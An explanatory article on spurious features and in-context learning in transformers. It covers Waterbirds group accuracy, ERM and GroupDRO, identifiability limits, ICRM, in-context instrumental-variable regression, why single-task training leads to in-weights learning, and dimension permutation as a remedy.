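# Can transformers learn from in-context examples to avoid spurious features, and what does training task diversity do for this?

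## What are spurious features, and what would it mean to avoid them in context?

A spurious feature is a property of the input that predicts the correct label in the data a model learns from, but not in the data it is later used on. The usual example is the background of a photograph. Cows mostly appear in pictures of pastures and camels in pictures of deserts, so a classifier can separate the two animals fairly well by looking at the ground, but it will then misjudge a cow on a beach. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes networks trained to recognise pneumonia that relied on metal tokens visible in chest X-rays from different hospitals instead of on signs of the disease. A core feature, such as the shape of the animal or the state of the lung, predicts the label in both sets of data.

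A more exact definition splits each input x into a core part and a spurious part. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) adopts a version in which the distribution of the core part given the label is the same in training and at test, while the distribution of the spurious part given the label differs. Other papers use a causal definition. In *DDB* (2025), core features causally determine the label, and spurious features correlate with it through accidents of how the dataset was assembled. The two definitions usually pick out the same features, but the first implies that no feature is spurious in itself. For example, the background of a photo is spurious when the task is to name the animal but core when the task is to name the landscape.

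### Waterbirds and its groups

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds, an image dataset in which they controlled the spurious feature, the background. They cut birds out of labelled photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water (ocean or lake) or land (forest). Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. In the validation and test images, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

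Write y = 0 for a landbird and y = 1 for a waterbird, and s = 0 for land and s = 1 for water. A group is one combination of label and spurious feature. Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, the main experimental work on avoiding spurious features in context, number the groups g = 2y + s. With the training counts that *ExMap* (2024) lists, the groups are:

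| g | Bird | Background | Training images | Kind of group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | landbird | land | 3,498 | majority |
| 1 | landbird | water | 184 | minority |
| 2 | waterbird | land | 56 | minority |
| 3 | waterbird | water | 1,057 | majority |

Majority groups follow the correlation between background and label, and minority groups break it. A rule that used only the background would label 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%) correctly, but would get every image in the minority groups, 1 and 2, wrong. On the balanced test images, it would do no better than chance.

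Average accuracy on data that resembles the training set hides this failure almost completely, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy across a task's groups. The background-only rule has a worst-group accuracy of zero. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) explains the measure's rationale, which is that a model that relies on core features should be about equally accurate in every group, while one that relies on the spurious feature will do badly where the correlation fails.

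Worst-group accuracy requires a single fixed task. If the task changes from one set of examples to the next, group 2 in one set is unrelated to group 2 in another. Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore use minority-group accuracy when the task varies. For each test input, they check whether it belongs to one of the rarest groups among its accompanying examples, then compute a single accuracy over all the inputs that do. This measure is more lenient. If a model scores 95% on one minority group and 75% on an equally common one, its minority-group accuracy is 85% and its worst-group accuracy is at most 75%, so the two measures are not directly comparable.

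### ERM, GroupDRO and 1-NN

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard way to train a classifier, chooses the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over the training examples, using only their inputs and labels. Ye and colleagues explain that ERM tends to pick up spurious features because nothing in the average loss distinguishes them from core ones. If a spurious attribute correlates strongly with the label and is easier to learn, minimising the loss favours it. On Waterbirds, the 56 waterbirds on land make up about 1% of the training examples, so a model can neglect them with little effect on the average loss. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network with ERM, it reached 97.3% average test accuracy (weighting the groups by their share of the training set) but 60.0% worst-group accuracy.

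Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) replaces the average with a maximum over groups:

min over θ of [ max over g of (average loss of θ on the training examples in group g) ]

The inner maximum is the loss on the group where the current model does worst, and the outer minimum chooses parameters that minimize that loss. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and scales each update by the weight of the example's group. Every training example must have a group label, so someone must already have identified the spurious feature and annotated it. The model does not need group labels at test time.

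The GroupDRO objective alone does not guarantee robustness, because a large network can fit every training image, which brings the loss near zero in all groups and leaves little worst-group loss to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues obtained 76.9% worst-group accuracy from GroupDRO on Waterbirds with ordinary regularisation. A much stronger penalty on large weights, which stopped the network from fitting the training set perfectly, raised this to 84.6%. The same penalty lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy to 21.3%, because a model that cannot fit every training image minimises its average loss by getting the rare ones wrong.

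The third comparison method, 1-NN (one nearest neighbour), involves no fitting. It finds the training example closest to the new input and copies its label. It needs inputs, labels and a measure of distance, and the choice of distance determines whether the spurious feature causes errors. If images with similar backgrounds lie close together, the nearest neighbour of a duck in a forest will be a woodpecker in a forest, so 1-NN will mislabel the duck.

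Harutyunyan and colleagues ran all three on Waterbirds after using DINOv2, a pretrained image network whose weights they kept fixed, to convert each image into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. With the whole training set, 1-NN reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.03%, ERM 84.23% and GroupDRO 92.43%. 1-NN did well because the embeddings represent objects more than backgrounds, so the researchers also made a harder variant, Waterbirds-severe, with an artificially strong background signal. ERM reached only 60.0% in the earlier work, so worst-group accuracies should be compared cautiously across experiments that represent the images differently.

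### In-context learning as a trained skill

People designed ERM, GroupDRO and 1-NN by hand. With in-context learning, a model instead acquires its learning procedure through training. The term comes from large language models, which can often label a new input correctly after seeing a few labelled examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, studied this ability in isolation by training transformers for it from scratch. A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of items, called tokens, and computes each output by drawing on other positions in the sequence. Each training sequence listed random inputs with their values under a new random function, such as a linear one, and the transformer had to predict the value for the next input. Because the function changed each time, memorizing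 any particular function would not have helped. On linear problems, the trained models' predictions were very close to those of ordinary least squares, the textbook method for fitting a line, although nobody had programmed that method in.

The same set-up works for classification. A sequence has the form

x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, xₙ, yₙ, xₙ₊₁

where the first n pairs are the context examples and the last input is the query. Let Sᵢ be the sequence cut off just after xᵢ, and let f(Sᵢ) be the probability that the transformer then assigns to label 1. The training loss is

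1/(n+1) × the sum over i = 1, …, n+1 of CE(yᵢ, f(Sᵢ)),

with CE(y, p) = −y log p − (1−y) log(1−p). This quantity, the cross-entropy, is small when the model gives the true label a high probability and grows without limit as that probability falls to zero. Each input in the sequence serves as a query in its turn, so a single sequence gives the model practice with every context length from zero to n. Training takes a great many sequences: by Harutyunyan and colleagues' account, the original experiments used 32 million for inputs of only 20 dimensions. After training the weights stay fixed, and the model handles a new sequence in one pass.

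The token after each context input can encode either the label alone or the whole group. The transformer then receives the same information as ERM in the first case and GroupDRO in the second, so the methods can be compared directly. For each of 8,192 test sequences, Harutyunyan and colleagues trained new ERM and GroupDRO models on the context examples and had every method predict the same query. They tuned the conventional methods separately for each context length but the transformer only once, which if anything favours the conventional methods. However, the transformer benefits from earlier training on millions of other sequences, possibly drawn from the same dataset, while ERM learns only from the context.

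A transformer trained on such sequences can ignore the examples in its context and instead store the rule from input to label in its weights, which is called in-weights learning. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) tested for the two kinds of learning separately. It measured in-context learning on image classes that were not in the training data and had randomly assigned labels, so models could only get the labels from the context. For in-weights learning, it used classes from training that did not appear in the context.

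### Two kinds of distribution shift

For in-context learners, "training" has two meanings. The transformer trains on many sequences, and within each sequence the context examples act as a small training set for the query. "Distribution shift" is ambiguous in the same way, and its two meanings are easy to confuse.

Context-to-query shift is a difference between the context examples and the query in the same sequence. It corresponds to the gap between training and test data, and it makes a feature spurious in context. In the Waterbirds evaluations of Harutyunyan and colleagues, the context comes from the training images, with minority groups making up 10% of each class, while the query comes from the test images, with all four groups equally likely. A context of 512 examples therefore has about 25 from each minority group. Background predicts the label for 90% of the context examples but doesn't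 help predict the query's label.

Task shift is a difference between the tasks in the transformer's training sequences and the tasks it is given afterwards. If a model is trained to separate waterbirds from landbirds and then asked to separate frogs from toads, that is a task shift, even if each frog-and-toad query comes from the same distribution as its context.

Theoretical work on in-context regression makes similar distinctions. In *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) distinguish three kinds of shift. In a task shift, the labelling functions at test come from a different distribution than in training. In a covariate shift, the context inputs at test come from a different distribution than in training. In a query shift, the query input comes from a different distribution than the context inputs. Their query shift is close to context-to-query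 shift but narrower, since one exact linear function labels both the context and the query. For a simplified one-layer transformer, they showed that a query shift does little harm if the context is long, because the examples then determine the function in every direction. With a short context, it can do a lot of harm. If the query points in a direction that no context example covers, the model predicts zero whatever the true value. Waterbirds is a much messier problem, but a waterbird in a forest is a roughly similar query, since the context contains few examples like it.

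*A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts* (Ahuja and Lopez-Paz, 2023) examines shifts that affect whole prompts. For example, a model might train on sequences of mostly positive inputs and then be tested on sequences of negative ones, with the labelling process unchanged. Because the context and the query shift together, performance under this shift is evidence about how far the model's learning procedure generalizes, but not about whether the model can handle a query that breaks a pattern in its own context.

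The two kinds of shift can occur separately or together. A transformer trained on Waterbirds sequences faces context-to-query shift but no task shift when it is tested on balanced Waterbirds queries. It faces only task shift when it has to classify frogs and toads photographed against random backgrounds. It faces both when the frogs in the context mostly sit on leaves and the toads on soil, but the query may show either animal on either surface. This last case is the one that tests a general ability to avoid spurious features.

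### Inferring the spurious feature or discounting a fixed one

Harutyunyan and colleagues describe the goal as a learner that can "detect spurious features from context and make predictions without employing them". High worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is not enough to show that a model does this, because a transformer trained only on Waterbirds could label waterbirds in forests correctly, and get the same score, in any of three ways. It may have stored the difference between the two kinds of bird in its weights and ignore the context. It may use the context to learn which label goes with which kind of bird, but discount the background no matter what the context contains. Or it may infer from the context that the background is the feature to discount.

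An experimenter can test whether a model learns the labels from its context by swapping them, so that every waterbird in the context is labeled 0 and every landbird 1. A model that ignores the context will get nearly everything wrong, while one that learns the labels from the context will adjust. This test doesn't show whether the model always discounts the background or infers from the examples that it should. To find out, the experimenter can exchange the roles of the two features, so that the label records the background, and the kind of bird correlates with the label in the context but not for the query. A model that always discounts the background will then discount the feature it needs. A model that infers the spurious feature from its examples should discount the kind of bird instead, provided the examples indicate that this is the unreliable feature.

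## What in the examples could show that a feature is spurious?

Labelled examples from a single source usually cannot show which of their features are spurious, because whether a feature is spurious depends on the data the query comes from.

Suppose the label is 0 or 1 with equal probability and each input has two binary features. Feature A matches the label 85% of the time and feature B 90% of the time, independently given the label. On average, 1,000 context examples then divide as follows:

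| | B matches the label | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A matches the label | 765 | 85 |
| A does not | 135 | 15 |

For a query from the same source, the best predictor adds the log-odds evidence from the two features. A has a weight of ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73 and B has a weight of ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20. B outweighs A when they disagree, so the best predictor always predicts the label that B indicates and is right 90% of the time.

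Now suppose B is spurious and unrelated to the query's label, while A still matches it 85% of the time. The predictor that follows B gets every query in the majority groups right and every query in the minority groups wrong, so its overall accuracy is 50%. Following A would give 85% accuracy in every group.

But if A is the spurious feature and B the core one, following A gives 50% accuracy and following B gives 90%. The context looks the same in both cases, so no procedure that uses only the context can follow the core feature in both, however many examples it has. If it follows B on a random 47% of the queries where the features disagree, and A on the rest, it scores about 69% in either case, and no predictor can guarantee more.

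Counterexamples are limited evidence that a feature is spurious. In the table, B fails on 100 examples and A on 150, so a learner that dropped the feature with more counterexamples would drop A, whether or not A was the spurious one. A counterexample weakens a feature's correlation with the label, but core features have counterexamples too if the labels are noisy. Counterexamples are more useful when the core feature predicts the label almost perfectly. If A matched every label, the best predictor would follow A, and it would not matter if B later stopped predicting the label. Even then, a learner may not find that predictor. In Waterbirds, the kind of bird determines the label exactly, and every context contained counterexamples, but transformers that Harutyunyan and colleagues trained in the conventional way were still less accurate on the minority groups.

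### The same data from two different processes

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this argument. Its example uses two environments, meaning sources of data with different conditions, such as two hospitals. In one version, the first feature is core and matches the label 75% of the time in both environments, while the second matches 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In the other version, the second feature is core and matches 85% of the time in both environments, while the first matches 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. When the two environments are mixed in equal parts, both versions produce the same joint distribution of features and labels. The theorem shows that any distribution in a broad class could also have been generated by another process with different core features. A method that finds core features without knowing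 the environments must therefore rely on an assumption about what such features are like.

Lin and colleagues used two datasets to show what happens when the assumption is wrong. CMNIST contains handwritten digits coloured red or green, where the digit's shape is the core feature and its colour is spurious. They built the second dataset, MCOLOR, so that colour is core and shape is spurious. In both test sets, the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

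| Method | Knows the environments? | Test accuracy on CMNIST | Test accuracy on MCOLOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | no | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

LfF (learning from failures) emphasises the examples that a shallow network gets wrong. EIIL uses an ERM model to guess which environment each example came from, and it works if that model relies mainly on the spurious feature. Colour is the stronger predictor in both datasets but is spurious only in CMNIST, so this condition holds in CMNIST and fails in MCOLOR. IRM (invariant risk minimisation) looks for features that support the same classifier in every environment. It was the only method that did well on both datasets, and it was given the environment labels.

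### Group labels and known environments

Group labels let a learner avoid the spurious feature in the two-feature case. If each context example comes with a note of B's value, and the learner knows to discount the noted feature, it can give equal weight to the four groups formed by B's value and the label. After this reweighting, B matches the label half the time and A still matches it 85% of the time, so the best predictor follows A.

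However, B's value was already visible in the input. The group labels add only the annotator's choice of B over A as the spurious feature, which required knowledge from outside the examples. If the annotator had marked A instead, the same procedure would have discarded A. Harutyunyan and colleagues accept this limit, writing that their learner generally needs annotations to tell core features from spurious ones because it receives data from a single environment. A transformer that receives group labels must still learn during training how to use them.

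If the context contains examples from several known environments, a learner can identify the spurious feature without being told which one it is. In the example from Lin and colleagues, one feature matches the label equally often in both environments and the other does not, but a learner can see this only if it knows which environment each example came from. *Fast and robust invariant generalized linear models* (2025) points out that simply pooling data from distinct environments does not remove the bias from spurious features. For transformers that predict from tables, *Entangled by Design* (2026) proposes stratifying the context by environment, a remedy that leaves the model unchanged.

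The environments also have to differ in the right way. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure this with a quantity γ, roughly the largest difference between environments in the average value of a spurious feature, given the core features. If γ is zero, even unlimited data may not identify the core features. If it is positive, and the environments between them disturb every spurious direction, then for one family of shifts the number of examples needed from each environment scales as

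k(d − k) / (|E| γ²),

where d is the number of input dimensions, k the number of core dimensions and |E| the number of environments. Halving γ quadruples the requirement, while doubling the number of environments only halves it. A few very different hospitals can therefore be worth more than many similar ones.

Zhou and colleagues also show that the core direction may be too hard to compute even when there are enough examples to identify it. They construct cases, some with only two environments, where an exhaustive search finds the core direction from a moderate number of examples, but any fast algorithm that found it would also solve a problem they assume to be intractable. This worst-case result depends on that unproved assumption. It would also apply to transformers, since a forward pass is a fast computation.

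### Unlabelled examples from the query's environment

The context might also contain unlabelled inputs from the query's environment. In *Context is Environment*, Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2024) use such inputs in a method called in-context risk minimisation (ICRM). At each training step, they draw a sequence of inputs from one environment and train a transformer to predict the label of each input from that input and the ones before it. The labels never enter the context. At test time, inputs arrive one by one from a new environment, and each becomes context for the ones after it.

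In their theory, ICRM without context makes the same predictions as ERM on the pooled training data. With unlimited context from a training environment, it matches the best predictor for that environment, provided the inputs are enough to work out the environment's relevant properties. They prove a similar result for new environments when the data in each class follow a Gaussian distribution. This result requires the new environment to resemble some training environment more than it resembles any training environment with the two classes swapped. Some such condition is hard to avoid, because unlabelled inputs may form two clusters with nothing to indicate which one is class 1.

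A linear example shows how context can help a model avoid a misleading feature. Let y = αx₁ + βμ + noise, where μ is the average of a second feature x₂ in the current environment. A model trained with ERM on x₁ and x₂ alone uses x₂ as a proxy for μ, and if x₁ and x₂ are correlated, it also gets α wrong. A model that can estimate μ from the context does not need this proxy and can recover α.

Gupta and colleagues tested ICRM on six image benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy in unseen environments for four of them.

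| Benchmark | What varies | ERM | ICRM, no context | ICRM, 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | writer | 79.3% | 78.7% | 87.8% |
| Rotated MNIST | rotation | 94.2% | 93.6% | 96.2% |
| Camelyon17 | hospital | 68.6% | 92.0% | 90.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet-C | image corruption | 31.8% | 38.3% | 39.2% |

Accuracy in the worst environment also rose, from 59.0% to 70.6% on FEMNIST and from 9.5% to 19.4% on Tiny ImageNet-C. On the first two benchmarks, the gain comes from the context at test time. On the other two, nearly all of the gain remains without context at test time, and Gupta and colleagues suggest that training with context led the network to learn better features. The architecture alone does not explain the gain, since the same network trained without context reached only 50.1% on Camelyon17.

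These benchmarks vary how the images look, and Gupta and colleagues left the study of shifts in correlations to future work. They also warned that in-context learners might "zoom-in" on harmful spurious correlations that predict well in certain environments. The best predictor for an environment uses every correlation that holds there. Using them all is right when the context and the query share an environment, as they do in ICRM, but wrong under context-to-query shift.

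In the two-feature case, unlabelled inputs from the query's environment could show the learner that something had changed, but not which feature had lost its relation to the label. A and B agree on 78% of the context examples, but on only 50% of inputs once B has no relation to the label. They would also agree on 50% if A had lost its relation to the label instead. To decide between the two, the learner would need to know from earlier environments which feature's relation to the label tends to vary.

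With that kind of experience, a learner could even use a spurious feature where it is reliable and drop it elsewhere. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) compares a contextual predictor with a method that chooses its input variables to suit the environment. In simulations with no irrelevant variables, and with training shifts that covered the test shifts, the contextual predictor was more accurate throughout. Both conditions favour the contextual predictor, and it is hard to guarantee in practice that training shifts will cover the test shifts.

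### Instruments and unconfounded examples

Sometimes a feature is legitimate but part of its correlation with the label is spurious, because a hidden variable (a confounder) affects both. For example, ability may raise both a person's years of schooling and their earnings, so the correlation between schooling and earnings overstates what an extra year of schooling would add. Economists call this problem endogeneity. One remedy is an instrument, a variable that affects the label only through the feature and is unrelated to the confounder. Distance to the nearest college might be an instrument for schooling if it affects earnings only through schooling.

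A one-dimensional version shows how this works. Let z be the instrument, u the confounder, and

x = z + u + ω,  y = βx + u + ε,

where z, u, ω and ε are independent with variance 1. Ordinary least squares on x and y converges to β + 1/3, because x carries information about u. More examples do not help, and ridge regression has the same problem. Two-stage least squares first regresses x on z, which keeps only the part of x that comes from the instrument, and then regresses y on that part. It converges to β.

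In *Transformers Handle Endogeneity in In-Context Linear Regression*, Liang, Balasubramanian and Lai (2025) showed that a transformer can carry out two-stage least squares in context. They proved that a looped transformer, which applies the same layers repeatedly, can run gradient descent on both stages at once, and that its error relative to two-stage least squares shrinks exponentially with the number of loops. They then trained one on about 19 million sequences, each with up to 50 context examples, five input variables and ten instruments. The confounder affected the context examples but not the query, and because of this shift, training favoured predicting with β over using the confounded slope.

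On new tasks, the trained transformer came close to two-stage least squares, and both beat ordinary least squares. The transformer did better than two-stage least squares when the instruments were weak, when they affected the inputs quadratically, and when there were only three instruments for five inputs. Three instruments cannot determine all five coefficients, so the last advantage presumably comes from what the transformer had learned about likely coefficients.

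The instruments occupied fixed positions in the input and were valid in every training task, so the transformer did not have to discover which variables were instruments. *Fast and robust invariant generalized linear models* notes that instrumental-variable methods require advance knowledge of which variables are free of confounding. With data from several environments, a method can search for the stable features without that knowledge.

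Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers with Endogenous In-Context Learning*, studied transformers trained on confounded data without instrumental variables. In their model, a hidden variable contributes to the label and also to each input feature j with strength rⱼ. For a simplified one-layer transformer, they derived that the trained weights differ from weights that would give unbiased predictions by an amount proportional to rⱼ. This also biases predictions on new tasks. Unlike the bias of ordinary least squares, this bias also depends on the sum of the strengths across features, so confounding in opposite directions can cancel out.

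The training data differs from that of Liang and colleagues. When confounding also affects the training queries, a model lowers its loss by exploiting the confounding, just as it does by following B in the two-feature case.

To correct a model already trained this way without changing its weights, Wang and colleagues collect a few examples known to be free of confounding. They put these in the context and record the model's predictions. They then prompt the model again with the prediction errors in place of the labels, and use the result to correct the first prediction. With a seven-layer transformer on non-linear data, this reduced the prediction error from 0.320 to 0.135 under mild confounding and from 0.750 to 0.290 under strong confounding. On a restaurant-popularity task built from Yelp reviews, a LLaMA language model had an average error of 23.8 points, and the better of two existing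 causal methods had an error of 21.2. The correction reduced LLaMA's error to 22.8 with 15 examples, which was still worse than the causal method, and to 16.7 with 60, which was better.

This method uses clean examples to show which feature is spurious, so someone has to know that they are clean. An experiment that sets the inputs at random can guarantee that they are. The method tolerates some contamination, but the bound on its bias grows with the share of contaminated examples and the strength of their confounding.

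### Assumptions learned in training

The remaining source of information is the learner's prior experience. When two hypotheses predict the context equally well, the examples don't change their relative probability, so the choice between them depends on what the learner already believed. An in-context learner acquires these beliefs from its training tasks.

Suppose a transformer trains on many versions of the two-feature case, and the stronger feature is spurious in 80% of them. Following the weaker feature then gives an average accuracy of 78% (0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 50%), and following the stronger one gives 58%. A transformer that minimises its training loss should learn to follow the weaker feature. If the stronger feature were spurious in less than about 53% of the versions, the same context should lead the transformer to follow the stronger feature.

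*In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva et al., 2025) reports this kind of dependence on training, though its tasks had no spurious features. Deora and colleagues trained transformers on a mixture of complex linear regression tasks, where all d input coordinates affected the output, and simple ones, where only the first half did. If a context from a simple task has at least d/2 examples but fewer than d, a rule using the first half of the coordinates and a rule using all of them can both fit the examples perfectly, but they usually predict different values for the query. The transformers' predictions were much closer to those of the rule using half the coordinates. A transformer trained only on complex tasks and given the same kind of context made predictions that matched the rule using all the coordinates.

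They found the same pattern with Markov chains, random sequences in which each symbol depends on the previous one (order 1) or on several previous ones (a higher order). Their explanation is Bayesian. For a sequence X of length T over V symbols, the probability of X under chains of order s is approximately

log p(X | s) ≈ (log-likelihood of the best-fitting chain) − ½ Vˢ(V − 1) log T.

The second term is a penalty for the number of free parameters, which for three symbols is 6 at order 1 and 54 at order 3. If an order-1 chain produced the sequence, both orders fit about equally well, so the smaller penalty gives order 1 the better score. If an order-3 chain produced it, order 3 fits better, and this outweighs its larger penalty once the sequence is long enough. A model trained only on order-3 chains kept using order-3 statistics on order-1 sequences, because it had no order-1 hypothesis to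 compare them with.

Transformers learned to use order-1 statistics even when the simpler order-1 chains made up only a tenth of the training mixture. Increasing the share of order-1 chains made order-3 statistics harder to learn. When a transformer trained on orders 1 and 3 was given order-2 sequences, it avoided the simplest statistics but did not clearly favor any others. Its learned preference therefore only partly carried over to a kind of task absent from training.

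Choosing between core and spurious features is harder than choosing between these hypotheses. A simple hypothesis spreads its probability over fewer datasets, so a context that fits it is evidence for it. But swapping which of A and B is core and which is spurious does not change the probability of the context, so the choice depends only on the prior.

A preference for simple rules can also lead a model to rely on a spurious feature. Deora and colleagues gave GPT-4 examples that fitted two rules, one copying the first bit of a string and the other taking a majority vote of three bits. When the rules disagreed on a query, GPT-4 mostly copied the first bit. If that bit had been spurious, this preference would have caused errors. Backgrounds and single words are often simpler cues than the features people want a model to use.

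To learn a useful prior, a transformer needs training tasks that contain spurious features and include queries on which those features fail to predict the label. Harutyunyan and colleagues made such tasks artificially by grafting, or overwriting some coordinates of a few examples in one class with values from the other class. A transformer can learn to detect the regularity this creates, but natural spurious features may not share it.

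## Why does a transformer trained on one task ignore its examples?

A transformer trained on a single task can do well without using its context examples, because the rule linking inputs to labels is the same in every training sequence. Harutyunyan and colleagues encountered this problem when they trained a transformer on Waterbirds in the standard way.

The transformer had the architecture of GPT-J, a published language model, but was much smaller, with six layers and 80 million parameters, and was trained from scratch. Each image entered the sequence as its DINOv2 embedding, followed by a label token, which was a fixed vector for one label and the negative of that vector for the other.

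Each of the 2 million training sequences contained 512 context examples and a query, all drawn from the Waterbirds training images. The two kinds of bird were equally common, and minority groups made up 10% of each class, as in the test contexts. The queries came from the same distribution as the context examples, so the background helped predict their labels too.

On balanced test queries, the trained model's worst-group accuracy was 87.0% with 4 context examples and 84.8% with 512. A learner that uses its examples should improve as it gets more of them, as ERM (63.0% to 88.5%) and 1-NN (65.3% to 93.4%) did over the same range. Four labelled images cannot account for an accuracy of 87%, so most of it must have come from the transformer's weights. With long contexts, the transformer did about as well as an ERM classifier trained on the whole training set (84.2%), which suggests it had become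 an ordinary Waterbirds classifier.

Harutyunyan and colleagues also trained and tested a transformer on contexts in which all four groups were equally common, which removed the spurious correlation. Worst-group accuracy rose slightly, to 86.1% with 128 examples, but the model still relied on in-weights learning, so the correlation was not the cause.

### Why storing the rule is enough

The correct label at each position in the sequence depends only on the image there, so a function of that image alone can bring the training loss close to zero. Such a function also has an advantage early in the sequence, because at the first position there are no examples and only a rule stored in the model's weights can do better than chance.

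The transformer also had many chances to store the rule. Its two million training sequences each contained 513 images, for a total of about a billion presentations, but these were drawn from only 4,795 distinct images. The average image therefore appeared more than 200,000 times, and each of the 56 images of waterbirds on land appeared about 900,000 times.

### When in-context learning appears and when it fades

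Fixed labels do not always lead to in-weights learning. In 2022, Chan and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by a query. Each character kept the same label throughout training, yet in-context learning still appeared when the data had certain properties. It grew stronger when more sequences were "bursty", meaning that the query's class appeared three times in the context, and when the number of classes rose from 100 to 1,600. It also grew stronger when each class had several possible labels and when the images within a class varied more. In-context learning needed both burstiness and a large number of classes. Waterbirds sequences are extremely bursty, since half of each context shares the query's label, but they have only two classes.

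In-context learning may also disappear as training continues. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on similar sequences for up to 50 million steps, a hundred times as long as the earlier experiments. Every context included the query's class, so a model could always find the label there. In-context learning emerged and then slowly gave way to in-weights learning, while the training loss kept falling. The Waterbirds transformer may also have gone through an early in-context phase, but we can't tell from its final accuracy.

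Singh and colleagues found that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, could stop the decline. It worked when they applied it to the image encoder or to the feed-forward layers, where earlier research had located stored facts, but not to the attention layers alone. Harutyunyan and colleagues used no weight decay. Adding it might have made their model store the rule more slowly, but a single fixed rule is very easy to store.

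Chan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, a different team from the 2022 one, offer a simple model of the choice between the two kinds of learning. Its prediction is

α × g(query) + (1 − α) × h(context, query).

Here g predicts from the query alone, and h averages the labels in the context, giving more weight to examples that resemble the query. α lies between 0 and 1 and can differ from input to input. Training shifts α towards whichever predictor has had the lower loss on that input. The error of g falls towards the best achievable level as the input recurs. The error of h has a floor that rises with the number of irrelevant labels in the context, because h always gives them some weight. The model therefore relies on the context for inputs it has rarely seen and on stored knowledge for inputs it has seen often. With longer training, the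 model sees even rare inputs many times, which is one reason in-context learning can fade.

In Waterbirds, each image recurs hundreds of thousands of times and half of the context labels are irrelevant, so both considerations favour g. However, the theory assumes that every training example is a fresh draw, which makes the training loss a fair estimate of the error on new inputs. The Waterbirds transformer was trained on the same images repeatedly and is large enough to memorise them, so the stored rule looks more accurate during training than it is on new images. This could explain why training produced a solution with a worst-group accuracy of 84.8%, even though an in-context solution can exceed 92%, as shown below.

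The same team found a similar effect in Gemini Nano, a small language model from Google. They fine-tuned it on eight questions about where particular people live, then gave it prompts that placed those people in a different city. The original model always answered with the city in the prompt, while the fine-tuned one sometimes answered with the city it had memorised.

### Why the stored rule gets ahead

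Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied the competition in two-layer transformers trained on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains. A network could memorise the chains and use the context to identify the current one, or it could estimate the transition probabilities from the context, which also works for new chains. In their account, the part of the network that predicts better early in training gains influence over the output and therefore receives larger updates. The other part receives smaller updates and may never develop, even if it would eventually have predicted better.

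To test this, they slowed the learning of the part of the network that generalises, and the network then needed about twice as many training chains before it generalised. When they made memorisation easier by telling the network which chain it was seeing, it needed about ten times as many. A transformer with only one task to memorise doesn't have to identify the task, so it can ignore the context.

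In-context learning also requires the transformer to learn more components than in-weights learning does. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) analysed a two-layer transformer in which the two kinds of learning competed. Learning was concentrated in four directions in weight space, three for in-context learning and one for in-weights learning.

*Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* (Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) describes two of the parts that in-context learning needs. Each label token has to collect information about the image before it, and the query has to find similar images and retrieve their labels. Neither part reduces the loss without the other. An exact copy of the query image in the context makes the matching trivial, which lets the first part develop. With such copies, in-context learning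 emerged on three datasets of natural images where burstiness alone had failed. In the experiments on handwritten characters, one copy per context was enough. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) also reports that repetition speeds up the learning of associative recall, the ability to retrieve an item paired with a cue.

Training on queries that are copies of context examples may not be enough if the rule is very easy to store. Harutyunyan and colleagues replaced a quarter of the training queries with such copies in one Waterbirds variant, which also drew its queries differently. Worst-group accuracy still did not improve with more context. It was 88.2% with 4 examples and 86.5% with 512. Bratulić and colleagues found no in-context learning with 200 classes of characters and no copies, but it appeared when they gave the query's class a wrong label in 20% of the sequences.

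### Shuffling the coordinates

Harutyunyan and colleagues solved the problem with dimension permutation. For each training sequence, they drew a new random order of the 768 coordinates and applied it to every embedding in the sequence, including the query.

Suppose each embedding has only four numbers, and the first is high for waterbirds and low for landbirds. Sequence 1 reorders them as (3, 1, 4, 2), so the original third number comes first, the original first number comes second, and so on. Sequence 2 reorders them as (2, 4, 3, 1).

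| Image | Original | In sequence 1 | In sequence 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| duck (label 1) | (9, 2, 4, 1) | (4, 9, 1, 2) | (2, 1, 4, 9) |
| woodpecker (label 0) | (1, 4, 9, 2) | (9, 1, 2, 4) | (4, 2, 9, 1) |

The number that identifies the bird is now second in sequence 1 and fourth in sequence 2. A stored rule based on the first number would mislabel both birds in sequence 1. To label a new image, the transformer has to work out from the examples which positions matter. Two examples are not enough to tell, because the duck and the woodpecker differ in every position, but more examples narrow down the possibilities.

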